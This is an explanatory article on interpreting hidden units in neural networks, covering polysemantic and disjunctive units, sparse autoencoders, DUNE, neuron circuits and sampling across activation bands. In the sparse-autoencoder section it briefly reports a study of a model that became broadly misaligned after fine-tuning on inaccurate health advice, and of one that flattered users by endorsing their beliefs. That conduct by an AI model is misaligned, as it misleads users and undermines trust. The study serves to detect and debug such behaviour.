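# Finding out what a hidden unit responds to: faithful inspection with dense activations, gradient-based explanations and units that have several triggers

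## What a hidden unit computes and what a faithful description of it must get right

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output. A hidden unit is any one of these numbers, which varies from input to input, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Researchers read activations to describe in words what a unit responds to, such as snow or Python code. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

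An accurate description of what a hidden unit responds to is useful for steering a model, editing it and tracing how it reached an answer. Such a description is easiest to get right when the unit has one trigger and is off nearly all the time. But many units are active on a large share of inputs, or have several triggers with nothing obvious in common. Someone who finds one of those triggers has no particular reason to look for others.

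### One number per input

The standard example of a hidden unit is a neuron in a feed-forward layer. It multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a nonlinearity to the sum, and the result is its activation. A common nonlinearity is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

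Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example with three neurons that all receive the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so ReLU sets its activation to 0. A sum of −0.01 would also have given 0, so a zero activation shows that the unit was off but not how far its sum was below zero.

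In a language model, such a neuron produces one number for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a convolutional image network, it produces a map with one number for every position in the image. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree over whether "neuron" means the whole map, which some call a channel, or a single point in it. Taking the largest value over all positions reduces the map to one number per image. Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums and can be active at positive or negative values, but these also produce one number per token.

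*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any scalar function of the network's input. This includes neurons, channels, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In each case, the thing to explain is the function from input to activation, and a description is a human-readable approximation of that function.

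A description of a unit is an approximation that may hold only for some inputs, as when "dog detector" is correct for photographs and wrong for cartoons. A claim about a unit therefore needs a stated distribution of inputs, because the description is a guess outside it. In practice, that distribution is given by a probing dataset, which is the set of inputs on which someone recorded the activations.

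### What silence is worth

A unit is sparse if it is near zero on almost all inputs, and dense if it takes sizeable values on many of them. Suppose a unit is active on one text in a thousand and the probing dataset holds 100,000 texts. The unit is then active on about 100 texts, few enough to read one by one. The other 99,900 can help refute a wrong description. If someone proposes "legal language" and the dataset contains contracts on which the unit is zero, the proposal is wrong. Now suppose the unit is active on 40% of the texts, at widely varying strengths, which leaves 40,000 to read. Whatever they have in common is likely to be vague, and a weak activation on a contract is not clear evidence for or against the proposal.

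Sparsity makes a feature easier to read, but what the feature responds to may still be odd. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* against treating sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. One of their examples is a learned feature that responds to words beginning with "e" except "elephant", because a separate feature responds to that word. The exception makes the feature sparser but harder to describe.

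### Units that any one of several conditions can activate

Take two conditions that have nothing to do with each other. Let x be 1 if a text is about chess and 0 if it is not, and let y be 1 if the text is in Portuguese and 0 if it is not. Here are three very small units that depend on x and y:

| x (chess) | y (Portuguese) | OR unit: u = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | AND unit: ReLU(x + y − 1) | Averaging unit: (x + y)/2 |
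|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The OR unit's formula subtracts from 1 a ReLU that equals 1 only if neither condition holds, so the unit is fully on when at least one does. A unit is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough to activate it, and each of those conditions is a disjunct. A plain neuron with equal positive weights on both conditions, ReLU(x + y), is also disjunctive. Its value is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many conditions hold, whereas the OR unit never exceeds 1. When both conditions are present, slightly strengthening or weakening either one doesn't change the OR unit's value. This state is called saturation, and it makes gradients misleading for such units.

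All three units in the table give 1 in the bottom row, so somebody who looked only at Portuguese texts about chess could not tell them apart. But the correct description is "chess or Portuguese" for the OR unit, "chess in Portuguese" for the AND unit, and "how many of the two conditions hold" for the averaging unit. Telling them apart requires texts that meet only one of the conditions.

Each added disjunct also makes a unit active more often. If 1% of texts are about chess, 1% are in Portuguese and the two are independent, the OR unit is active on 1.99% of texts and the AND unit on 0.01%. A unit with ten independent disjuncts at 1% each is active on about 9.6%. Density is therefore a reason to suspect several triggers, but it isn't proof, because a dense unit may have a single common trigger, such as a comma.

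### Several triggers, or one that the reader has no word for

Oikarinen and colleagues use the example of a "pets" unit, which is active on dogs and on cats. Either animal is enough to activate it, so the OR formula fits, but the unit isn't puzzling because readers already have the concept "pet". A unit for dogs and staplers would fit the same formula but look like a disjunction, because readers have no concept that includes both and excludes everything else.

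Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image network that recognises scenes. For each unit, they searched for the formula of up to ten labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched the image regions where the unit was most active. They then inspected 128 of the units by eye. They judged that 40 of these (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts and that the other 88 responded to something coherent. For 28 of the 88, however, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, and what the unit detected was clear only from the images. One unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

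With such a label, a single word might have replaced the whole formula. If nobody had looked at the pictures, the unit would have been recorded as having three unrelated triggers. The 31% therefore depends on what the inspectors could recognise, and other inspectors might well have classified a few units differently. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. The number of triggers also depends partly on how finely the concepts are divided. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for splitting a polysemantic neuron into separate concepts, and the user chooses how fine the split is.

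Choosing between the competing readings is partly an empirical question, because they make different predictions. A unit for pets should be active on a hamster, while a unit for dogs or cats should not. The probing dataset in the example from Oikarinen and colleagues consists of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "dog or cat" pick out the same three of those images, so distinguishing them would take another image, such as one of a hamster.

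### Polysemanticity and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several concepts that a person would call unrelated. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, mentions a neuron active on both cats and cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons in the image classifier ResNet50, one that responds to lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials, so one could count two triggers or three for the second neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 random neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They typically activated in multiple unrelated contexts, and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder were much easier to interpret.

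A unit is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough to activate it fully, and polysemantic if it responds to conditions that a person sees as unrelated. Researchers often model polysemantic units as disjunctive, but a unit can have one property without the other. The pets unit is disjunctive because a dog or a cat is enough to activate it, but it is not polysemantic because people see dogs and cats as related. The averaging unit responds to two unrelated conditions, but neither alone is enough for full activation. Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron also requires that changing its activation influences the model's behaviour for both concepts.

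The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small ReLU networks with synthetic data, for instance with five features and two dimensions. A geometric example shows how superposition can give a unit several triggers. Suppose five feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and a neuron reads along one of them. It gets 1 from that feature, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 from each neighbouring feature, and about −0.81 from each of the other two, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore has one strong trigger and two weak ones. If the strong trigger occurs together with one of the negative features, the two interfere, and the sum falls to 0.19, so the neuron barely responds to its main trigger.

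This arrangement is useful only if collisions are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that sparse features seldom occur at the same time, and that the network can tolerate errors too small to hurt its performance. For example, two independent features that each appear on one input in a thousand appear together on one in a million.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are no more features than neurons, so finding several triggers in a unit does not show what caused them. It is also unsettled how serious a problem polysemanticity is. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a sparse learned substitute for a layer. On the inputs that activated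 each unit most strongly, neurons were about as easy to interpret as the learned features. Over the full range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret, and their broader activations fell into several coherent clusters. A unit with one strong trigger and several weak ones would look roughly like this, although the toy geometry does not prove anything about a large model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for getting as much as possible out of neurons before moving on to other units.

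### What drives the unit, and what the unit drives

A description of a unit's triggers concerns the path from the input to the unit. This path is easy to confuse with the path from the unit to the output, because people study both with gradients, attributions and ablations. The gradient of one quantity with respect to another is the rate at which the first changes when the second changes by a tiny amount. An attribution gives each part of an input, or each upstream component, a score for how much it contributed to a given value. An ablation replaces a part of the input or network with zero, an average or its value on another input, and measures the effect.

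The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input measures how strongly each part of the input affects the unit. The gradient of the output with respect to the activation measures how strongly the unit affects the output. By the chain rule, a word's influence on the output through that unit is the product of these gradients. A product near zero may therefore mean that the word has little effect on the unit or that the unit has little effect on the output, so finding the unit's triggers requires differentiating the activation itself.

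The inputs that activate a unit can differ a good deal from the unit's effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that pushes the model towards the concept of war. Together, these suggest that the feature represents trade wars and bidding wars. They tested some 12,000 units across four language models. Descriptions based on the most activating inputs were generally better at predicting what activates a unit, while those based on its effect on the output were better at predicting what amplifying it does, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Combining the two kinds of description usually worked best on both tests.

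Ablating a unit also measures its effect on the output. Feucht and Bau report that removing a "snow" unit from a scene classifier lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. This is good evidence that the network uses the unit to recognise ski resorts, but it doesn't show what else might activate it.

### Covering, excluding and naming the cause

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "faithful" only for descriptions that take account of both paths. On the input side alone, a description is faithful if it correctly predicts which inputs from the stated distribution activate the unit, how strongly, and what in those inputs causes the activation.

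A faithful description must cover all the inputs that activate the unit and exclude those that do not. "Chess" is true of the OR unit but misses Portuguese texts about anything else. "Games, or any Romance language" covers all the activating inputs but wrongly includes football and French. A description can pick out the right inputs and still be wrong about how strongly they activate the unit. "Chess or Portuguese" picks out exactly the texts on which the averaging unit is above zero, but omits that most of them activate it at half strength.

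Finally, the description must name the actual cause in each case, and a description that predicts every activation in the dataset can still get the cause wrong. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. On a dataset of such photographs, "fish" would predict very well when a unit that responds to fingers activates. Strongly activating examples show what accompanies an activation, but finding out what causes it requires changing the input, for example by showing a fish with no hand in the picture. With a disjunctive unit, the cause also varies between inputs, so it may be chess in one text and Portuguese in another. For a Portuguese text about chess, the OR unit has two causes, each sufficient and neither necessary. An account that credits only chess, or that gives each condition half the credit as would be right for the averaging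 unit, is wrong about the cause even though it predicts the activation exactly.

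## Choosing which units to inspect when many are active at once

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers of 9,216 gated neurons each, or 239,616 activations per token. These activations are almost never exactly zero. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has nine tokens, counting the start marker, so it produces about two million non-zero activations, too many for anyone to read.

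Researchers narrow down which units to inspect in different ways. Some keep the neurons and rank them by their effect on the output. Others replace the neurons with learned units that are rarely active, or split each neuron into simpler parts that add up to it.

### Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests neuron ranking on subject-verb agreement in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and has to continue with "does" rather than "do". The measure of success, m, is the model's score (logit) for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, here "The athletes that the managers like". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs and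 tested the ranking on 40 others.

The neurons at the top of the ranking form a candidate circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to do the task. To test it, the researchers ablated neurons by setting them to their average over a dataset, and computed two scores:

- faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)
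- completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If m is 3.8 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If m is 0.4 for the rest of the model without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.1.

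The second score matters because a network may contain two groups of neurons, either of which can determine the verb on its own. A circuit made of one group would have a faithfulness near 1. But the other group would still do the task after the circuit was removed, so the circuit's completeness would also be near 1. Both scores are based on task performance, so a circuit can do well on them even if every description of its neurons is wrong.

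The size of the circuit depends heavily on where in the layer one measures activity. A feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations and then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, to produce 4,096 outputs. Earlier work had compared learned features with these outputs. Ranking the activations before the down-projection instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers hypothesize that features tend to line up with individual neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Each output, by contrast, is a weighted sum of all the neuron activations.

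With integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. RelP, a newer gradient-based method, eliminated this difference. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron once for each token position at which it matters. Neurons before the down-projection also gave much smaller circuits than the layer's outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the ranking used single sentences instead of pairs.

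Two hundred neurons are few enough to inspect, but the agreement task is simple. For one question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same method returned 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. This is good evidence that those groups matter, but the selection favoured neurons that were easy to interpret and left most of the 257 out of the explanation.

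The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons probably ranked high because the score for single prompts multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, so a neuron that is always strongly active can score well without responding to anything in the prompt. Comparing two prompts avoids this. If a is a neuron's activation, the score becomes

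score = (a on the source prompt − a on the destination prompt) × (gradient of m with respect to a).

A neuron that is at 5.0 on both prompts now scores zero, however steep its gradient.

A small exploratory study applied this score to Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as one about Dallas and one about San Francisco. The top-ranked neurons peaked more sharply than usual. Their highest activation within a prompt averaged 7.95 standard deviations from the prompt's mean, compared with 4.13 for all neurons, though both figures varied widely between neurons. In one experiment, changing the top 100 neurons shifted the logit difference between two candidate tokens by 11, while changing random neurons shifted it by 0.05.

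One commenter objected that the large effect is unsurprising, because sorting by gradient would find influential neurons even if the neurons were random. The reply was that the top neurons are surprisingly readable. But the sorting may also partly explain the sharper peaks, since a neuron with sharp peaks is more likely to have different activations on two prompts. A sharp peak doesn't imply a single trigger, because a unit with three unrelated triggers can respond sharply to each. The study took about 20 hours, and its author was less confident that the result would hold for other tasks and models.

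### Learning a sparser set of units

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a few learned features. For example, in a layer with only two neurons, a text about chess might set them to (0.8, 0.6) and a text in Portuguese might set them to (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron is at 0.8 in both cases, so its activation alone doesn't distinguish the texts. The autoencoder could have a dictionary of three directions: (0.8, 0.6) for chess, (0.8, −0.6) for Portuguese and (−1, 0) for something else.

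To encode the chess text, the autoencoder multiplies the activations by each direction, adds up the products, subtracts 0.3 and applies ReLU:

- chess: 0.64 + 0.36 − 0.3 = 0.7
- Portuguese: 0.64 − 0.36 − 0.3 = −0.02, which becomes 0
- something else: −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1, which becomes 0

Only the chess feature is on. To decode, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's activation by its direction and adds up the results, which gives 0.7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.56, 0.42). Subtracting 0.3 turned off the Portuguese feature, but it also made the reconstruction smaller than the original (0.8, 0.6). Training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping few features active.

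In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of this compromise in DINOv2, an image model. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on a layer of 768 neurons, giving each autoencoder eight times as many features as the layer has neurons. In the table, "readability" is the correlation, in percent, between a unit's activations on new images and those predicted from the single concept that describes it best. "Variance kept" measures how well the features reconstruct the layer, and "agreement" is the average similarity between features from separate training runs on the same data.

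| Units | Readability | Classification accuracy | Variance kept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% | – |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% | 13% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 30.2 | 82.1% | 88.7% | 51% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% | 78% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% | 87% |

The autoencoders that made the units much more readable lost 10–15% of the variance and up to three points of accuracy, but the units of the one that lost almost nothing were less readable than the neurons they replaced. Agreement between some runs was also low, so a second run may produce a noticeably different list of a model's features.

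What an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also matter for a circuit. In the agreement experiments on Llama, circuits made of autoencoder features could include this reconstruction error as a separate unit. A circuit that includes it can score well even though part of the computation happens in the error, which nobody has described.

Learned features can also divide concepts awkwardly. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broader one. For example, there may be separate features for chess openings and chess endgames but none for chess as a whole. In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases, such as when the feature for words beginning with "e" does not activate on "elephant".

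An autoencoder also doesn't guarantee that each feature is sparse. One common design keeps the 20 largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. This limits how many features are active at once, but the same feature can be among the 20 on almost every input, which makes it as dense as the neurons it was meant to replace.

Large dictionaries also make ranking necessary again. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, typically use a dictionary of two million features, far too many to ablate one at a time. They estimate each feature's effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the feature's current value and its average. In one case, they studied a model that had become more broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information. They compared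 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one not, and selected the 100 features whose estimated effects differed most between the two.

They also made a second list, of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. When they amplified or suppressed features from both lists, more of those on the first list changed how often the models misbehaved. A feature can therefore be much more active in a misaligned model without doing much to cause the misbehaviour. They acknowledge that their estimate is poor where the output is saturated, so a feature that matters there may rank low.

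A more radical option is to train the language model itself with most of its weights at zero, so that each neuron takes input from only a few others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites work on such models as evidence that building sparsity into a model makes it easier to interpret. This approach requires training a new model, so it cannot explain a unit in an existing one. The new model's units can still be disjunctive, since ReLU(x + y) needs only two non-zero weights.

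### Splitting a neuron into parts that add up to it

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", avoids the reconstruction error by dividing up a neuron's own incoming weights. Suppose a neuron has no bias and takes input from three units in the layer below: one that responds to chess (weight 2), one that responds to Portuguese (weight 2) and one that is on for every text (weight 0.6).

1. DUNE collects the inputs on which the neuron is most active, here some texts about chess and others in Portuguese.
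2. For each input, it multiplies each incoming value by its weight. This gives (2, 0, 0.6) for a chess text and (0, 2, 0.6) for a Portuguese one. It rescales these lists to the same length and groups similar ones, which produces two clusters.
3. It makes one subunit per cluster and gives each weight to the subunit whose cluster relies on it most. If there is no clear winner, it divides the weight equally. The chess subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0.3) and the Portuguese subunit gets (0, 2, 0.3).
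4. It adds the subunits together to recover the neuron.

On a chess text, the subunits give 2.3 and 0.3, which add up to the neuron's pre-activation of 2.6. On a text that is neither about chess nor in Portuguese, they give 0.3 each, for a total of 0.6. The sum equals the neuron's pre-activation on every input, including inputs not given to DUNE, because the subunits' weights add up to the original weights.

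On the DINOv2 layer, the subunits scored 34.1 for readability, about the same as the best autoencoder in the table, with no loss of accuracy or variance. As a control, Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's weights into random groups. This raised readability only from 10.5 to 13.4, so most of the gain came from the clusters rather than from having more units. Repeated runs agreed at 92%.

The results were less impressive in other models. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, the subunits scored 18.5 for readability, compared with 18.2 for the original neurons and 33.0 for the best autoencoder. In the language model Gemma 3 270M, some autoencoders did better than DUNE on a test in which a language model predicts where a unit is active from a description of it. The standard version of the test counts anything above 1% of a unit's maximum as active. With a threshold of 25%, DUNE had the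 highest score. Subunits rarely have zero activation, as the 0.3 in the example shows, so a low threshold counts many weak activations that have little to do with the subunit's main trigger.

Even if the parts add up exactly, they may not correspond to the neuron's triggers. DUNE assumes that different triggers reach the neuron through different units in the layer below. If a single unit there already responds to both chess and Portuguese, the two kinds of text produce the same pattern of contributions, and DUNE cannot separate them. DUNE can also miss a weak trigger. Some DINOv2 runs used only the 400,000 strongest of roughly 2.6 million activations, so a trigger whose activations all fell below that cut-off would not have had a cluster.

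The number of subunits is also partly a choice. One neuron in Gemma 3 270M responded to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and DUNE split it into 19 subunits. But the researchers had adjusted their settings to make DUNE produce about as many units as the autoencoders, so the 19 subunits are not evidence that the neuron has 19 triggers.

### Triggers that the task never shows

As with the "snow" unit, a unit's large effect on a task doesn't show what else activates it. Suppose the "chess or Portuguese" unit ranks first on English questions about chess. If it had ten more triggers and none of them occurred in the prompts, its rank would be the same, and so would the faithfulness and completeness of its circuit.

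The agreement circuits contain neurons that also respond to things outside the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes one that takes positive values at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative values on plural forms in other languages, including German and Ukrainian. The agreement prompts contain no names joined by "and" and no foreign words, so they would not reveal these triggers. The triggers all relate to plurals, so perhaps a single description could cover them. This is less plausible for another neuron in the circuit, whose automatic description mentions chemical production for positive values and French verb forms such as "pourrait" for negative ones. That description may be wrong, but the agreement prompts could not show that either.

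Ranking can hide even a trigger that occurs in the task, because the scores are averages over prompts. A neuron that adds 2 to m on 1% of the prompts and nothing on the rest scores 0.02, and one that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half scores zero.

Ranking the same units on a second task can correct a description that is too narrow. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same feature ranked first in both the health-information model and a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Someone who had seen only one of these cases might have called it a feature for misalignment, or for telling users what they want to hear. But in ordinary web text it was most active on political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and amplifying it made a model's writing aggressive and inflammatory, so they named it the "provocative" feature.

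## Collecting inputs across the whole range of a unit's activation

Researchers usually find out what a unit responds to by running every input in the probing dataset through the network, recording the unit's activation on each, and reading the few inputs with the highest activations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their dataset combined about a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. For each description, a language model read 10 to 20 of the excerpts on which the neuron was most active and proposed what they had in common.

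Inspecting only the 20 texts that activate a unit most strongly works well for a sparse unit with one trigger. Those 20 are a fifth of the texts to explain if the unit is active on 100 texts, but only 0.05% if it is active on 40,000.

Sorting can also hide a trigger or make two triggers look like one. For example, a set of 100,000 texts might contain 1,000 about chess and 1,000 in Portuguese, with 10 texts in both groups. The neuron ReLU(x + y) outputs 2 on those 10 texts and 1 on the 1,980 that are in only one group. Its top ten examples are therefore all Portuguese texts about chess, and anyone who reads only these will take it for an AND unit. If chess has a weight of 3 and Portuguese a weight of 2, the same 10 texts come first, followed by the 990 other chess texts. A reader would have to read 1,000 texts before reaching the first Portuguese text on another subject.

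Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on activations below the top range, which their descriptions may not cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top inputs

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the top examples leave out. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and set each of its channels to zero in turn, recording how the network's answers changed on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They defined a channel's impact on one image as

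impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2.

To calculate the change in accuracy, an image is scored 1 if the network classifies it correctly only with the channel, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise. This score is then divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct class. The change in loss is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. A positive impact means the channel helps.

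They then ranked the images by the channel's activation, averaged over all positions in the image, and computed

Top Impact(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top fraction β of images) / (sum of |impact| over all images).

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. The averages over channels were as follows:

| Images included | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
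| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% (1,000 images) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% (5,000 images) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% (25,000 images) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The earlier description methods MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use 15 and 100 images, respectively. Each of the top 15 images contributes almost nine times as much to the channel's effect as an average image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of it.

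The figures may somewhat overstate the importance of weak activations. A dense channel is rarely at zero, so setting it to zero can disturb the later layers even on images where its activation is ordinary and carries little information. Setting it to its average instead would remove some of that disturbance. Top Impact also concerns the effect on the output, which can be large for an input that reveals no new trigger.

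In one case, however, the lower activations revealed a new trigger. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of unit 136, a channel in the last block, into eight equal-width bands from zero to its maximum and plotted which kinds of image fell into each. The top bands contained mostly snow and skiing, while dog-like animals made up a large share of the lower ones. The older methods they compared described only the top activations and missed the dogs. Another channel, unit 140, responded to birds across its whole range, but to different types at different activation strengths.

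Lower bands are easy to misread. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so some dogs will appear in any band, and they suggest that the unit responds to dogs only if there are more of them than expected by chance. Because activations are averaged over positions, a picture with a small skier in the corner can also land in a low band, even though the trigger is the same as in the top band.

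### Sampling from every band

A better procedure is to divide the activation range into bands and read a random sample from each. Suppose a dense unit is active on 40,000 of 100,000 texts, and someone reads 20 texts from each band to see how many are about chess:

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Texts in the band | Texts read | Weight per text read | About chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 100 | 20 | 5 | 18 |
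| 50–75% | 1,900 | 20 | 95 | 10 |
| 25–50% | 8,000 | 20 | 400 | 4 |
| Above 0 to 25% | 30,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 1 |
| 0 | 60,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 0 |

Each text's weight is the number of texts in its band divided by the number read from that band, so each text read from the 50–75% band stands for 95 texts. Of the 80 texts read on which the unit was active, 33 are about chess, or 41%. Applying the weights gives an estimate of 18 × 5 + 10 × 95 + 4 × 400 + 1 × 1,500 = 4,140 chess texts, or about 10% of those that activate the unit. Ignoring the weights therefore overstates the share of chess texts by a factor of about four, and can also distort a score for the description.

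The weights also show where the estimate is fragile. The one chess text in the weakest active band adds 1,500 to the total, so the estimate would have been 2,640 if the reader had drawn no chess texts from that band. Further reading should therefore go into the bands with large weights, unless the activations there are too weak to affect the output much.

Bands of equal width keep the rare strong activations separate. Splitting the 40,000 active texts by rank into five groups of 8,000 would instead put the strongest 100 in a group with 7,900 weaker ones, and a sample of 20 from that group would include any of the strongest 100 only about a quarter of the time.

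Reading 20 texts from a band is usually enough to notice a common trigger but not a rare one. If a trigger accounts for a share p of the band, the chance that n random texts include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 texts, this is 12% if the trigger accounts for a tenth of the band and 82% if it accounts for a hundredth. A reader needs about 300 texts for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer trigger at least once, and may well dismiss a single example as noise. Reading more texts helps only with triggers that the dataset contains.

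A unit's behaviour is harder to summarise over a wider range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng cite an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people could often make sense of a unit's very highest activations but had much more difficulty with a larger part of its range. To address this, Oikarinen and Weng described each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to all its activations.

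### Gated units have two ends

A ReLU neuron's activation is never below zero, so sorting from the bottom gives only a long list of inputs on which it is off. A gated neuron can be strongly active in either direction. In Llama models, its activation is

SiLU(a) × b, where SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a)).

Here a, called the gate, and b are the neuron's two weighted sums. SiLU is close to ReLU when a is far from zero, but it dips slightly below zero when a is a little negative, reaching about −0.28 at its lowest. Gemma models use a similar function called GeLU. The signs of a and b give these cases:

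| Gate a | b | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 2 or −2 | about 0 |

A strong activation normally needs a clearly positive gate, and b then determines the sign. The neuron's output is a fixed list of weights multiplied by its activation, so a positive activation adds those weights to the model's running state and a negative one subtracts them. Inputs at the two ends of the range therefore have opposite effects on the model, and a single description for both would obscure this even if the inputs had something in common.

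The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both the weights for b and the output weights reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. Someone who reads only the highest activations would therefore describe different inputs in two networks that compute the same thing. They would also miss about half of the large activations, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these were positive and negative about equally often, with a positive gate in both cases.

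Choi and colleagues therefore collected and described examples separately for the two ends of each neuron. One neuron was most negative on texts about places in the American Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra". The two descriptions are related in this case, but taking absolute values and reading only the examples with the largest would have mixed the two sets. The result would have suggested something like "American geography", without showing that east and west push the model in opposite directions.

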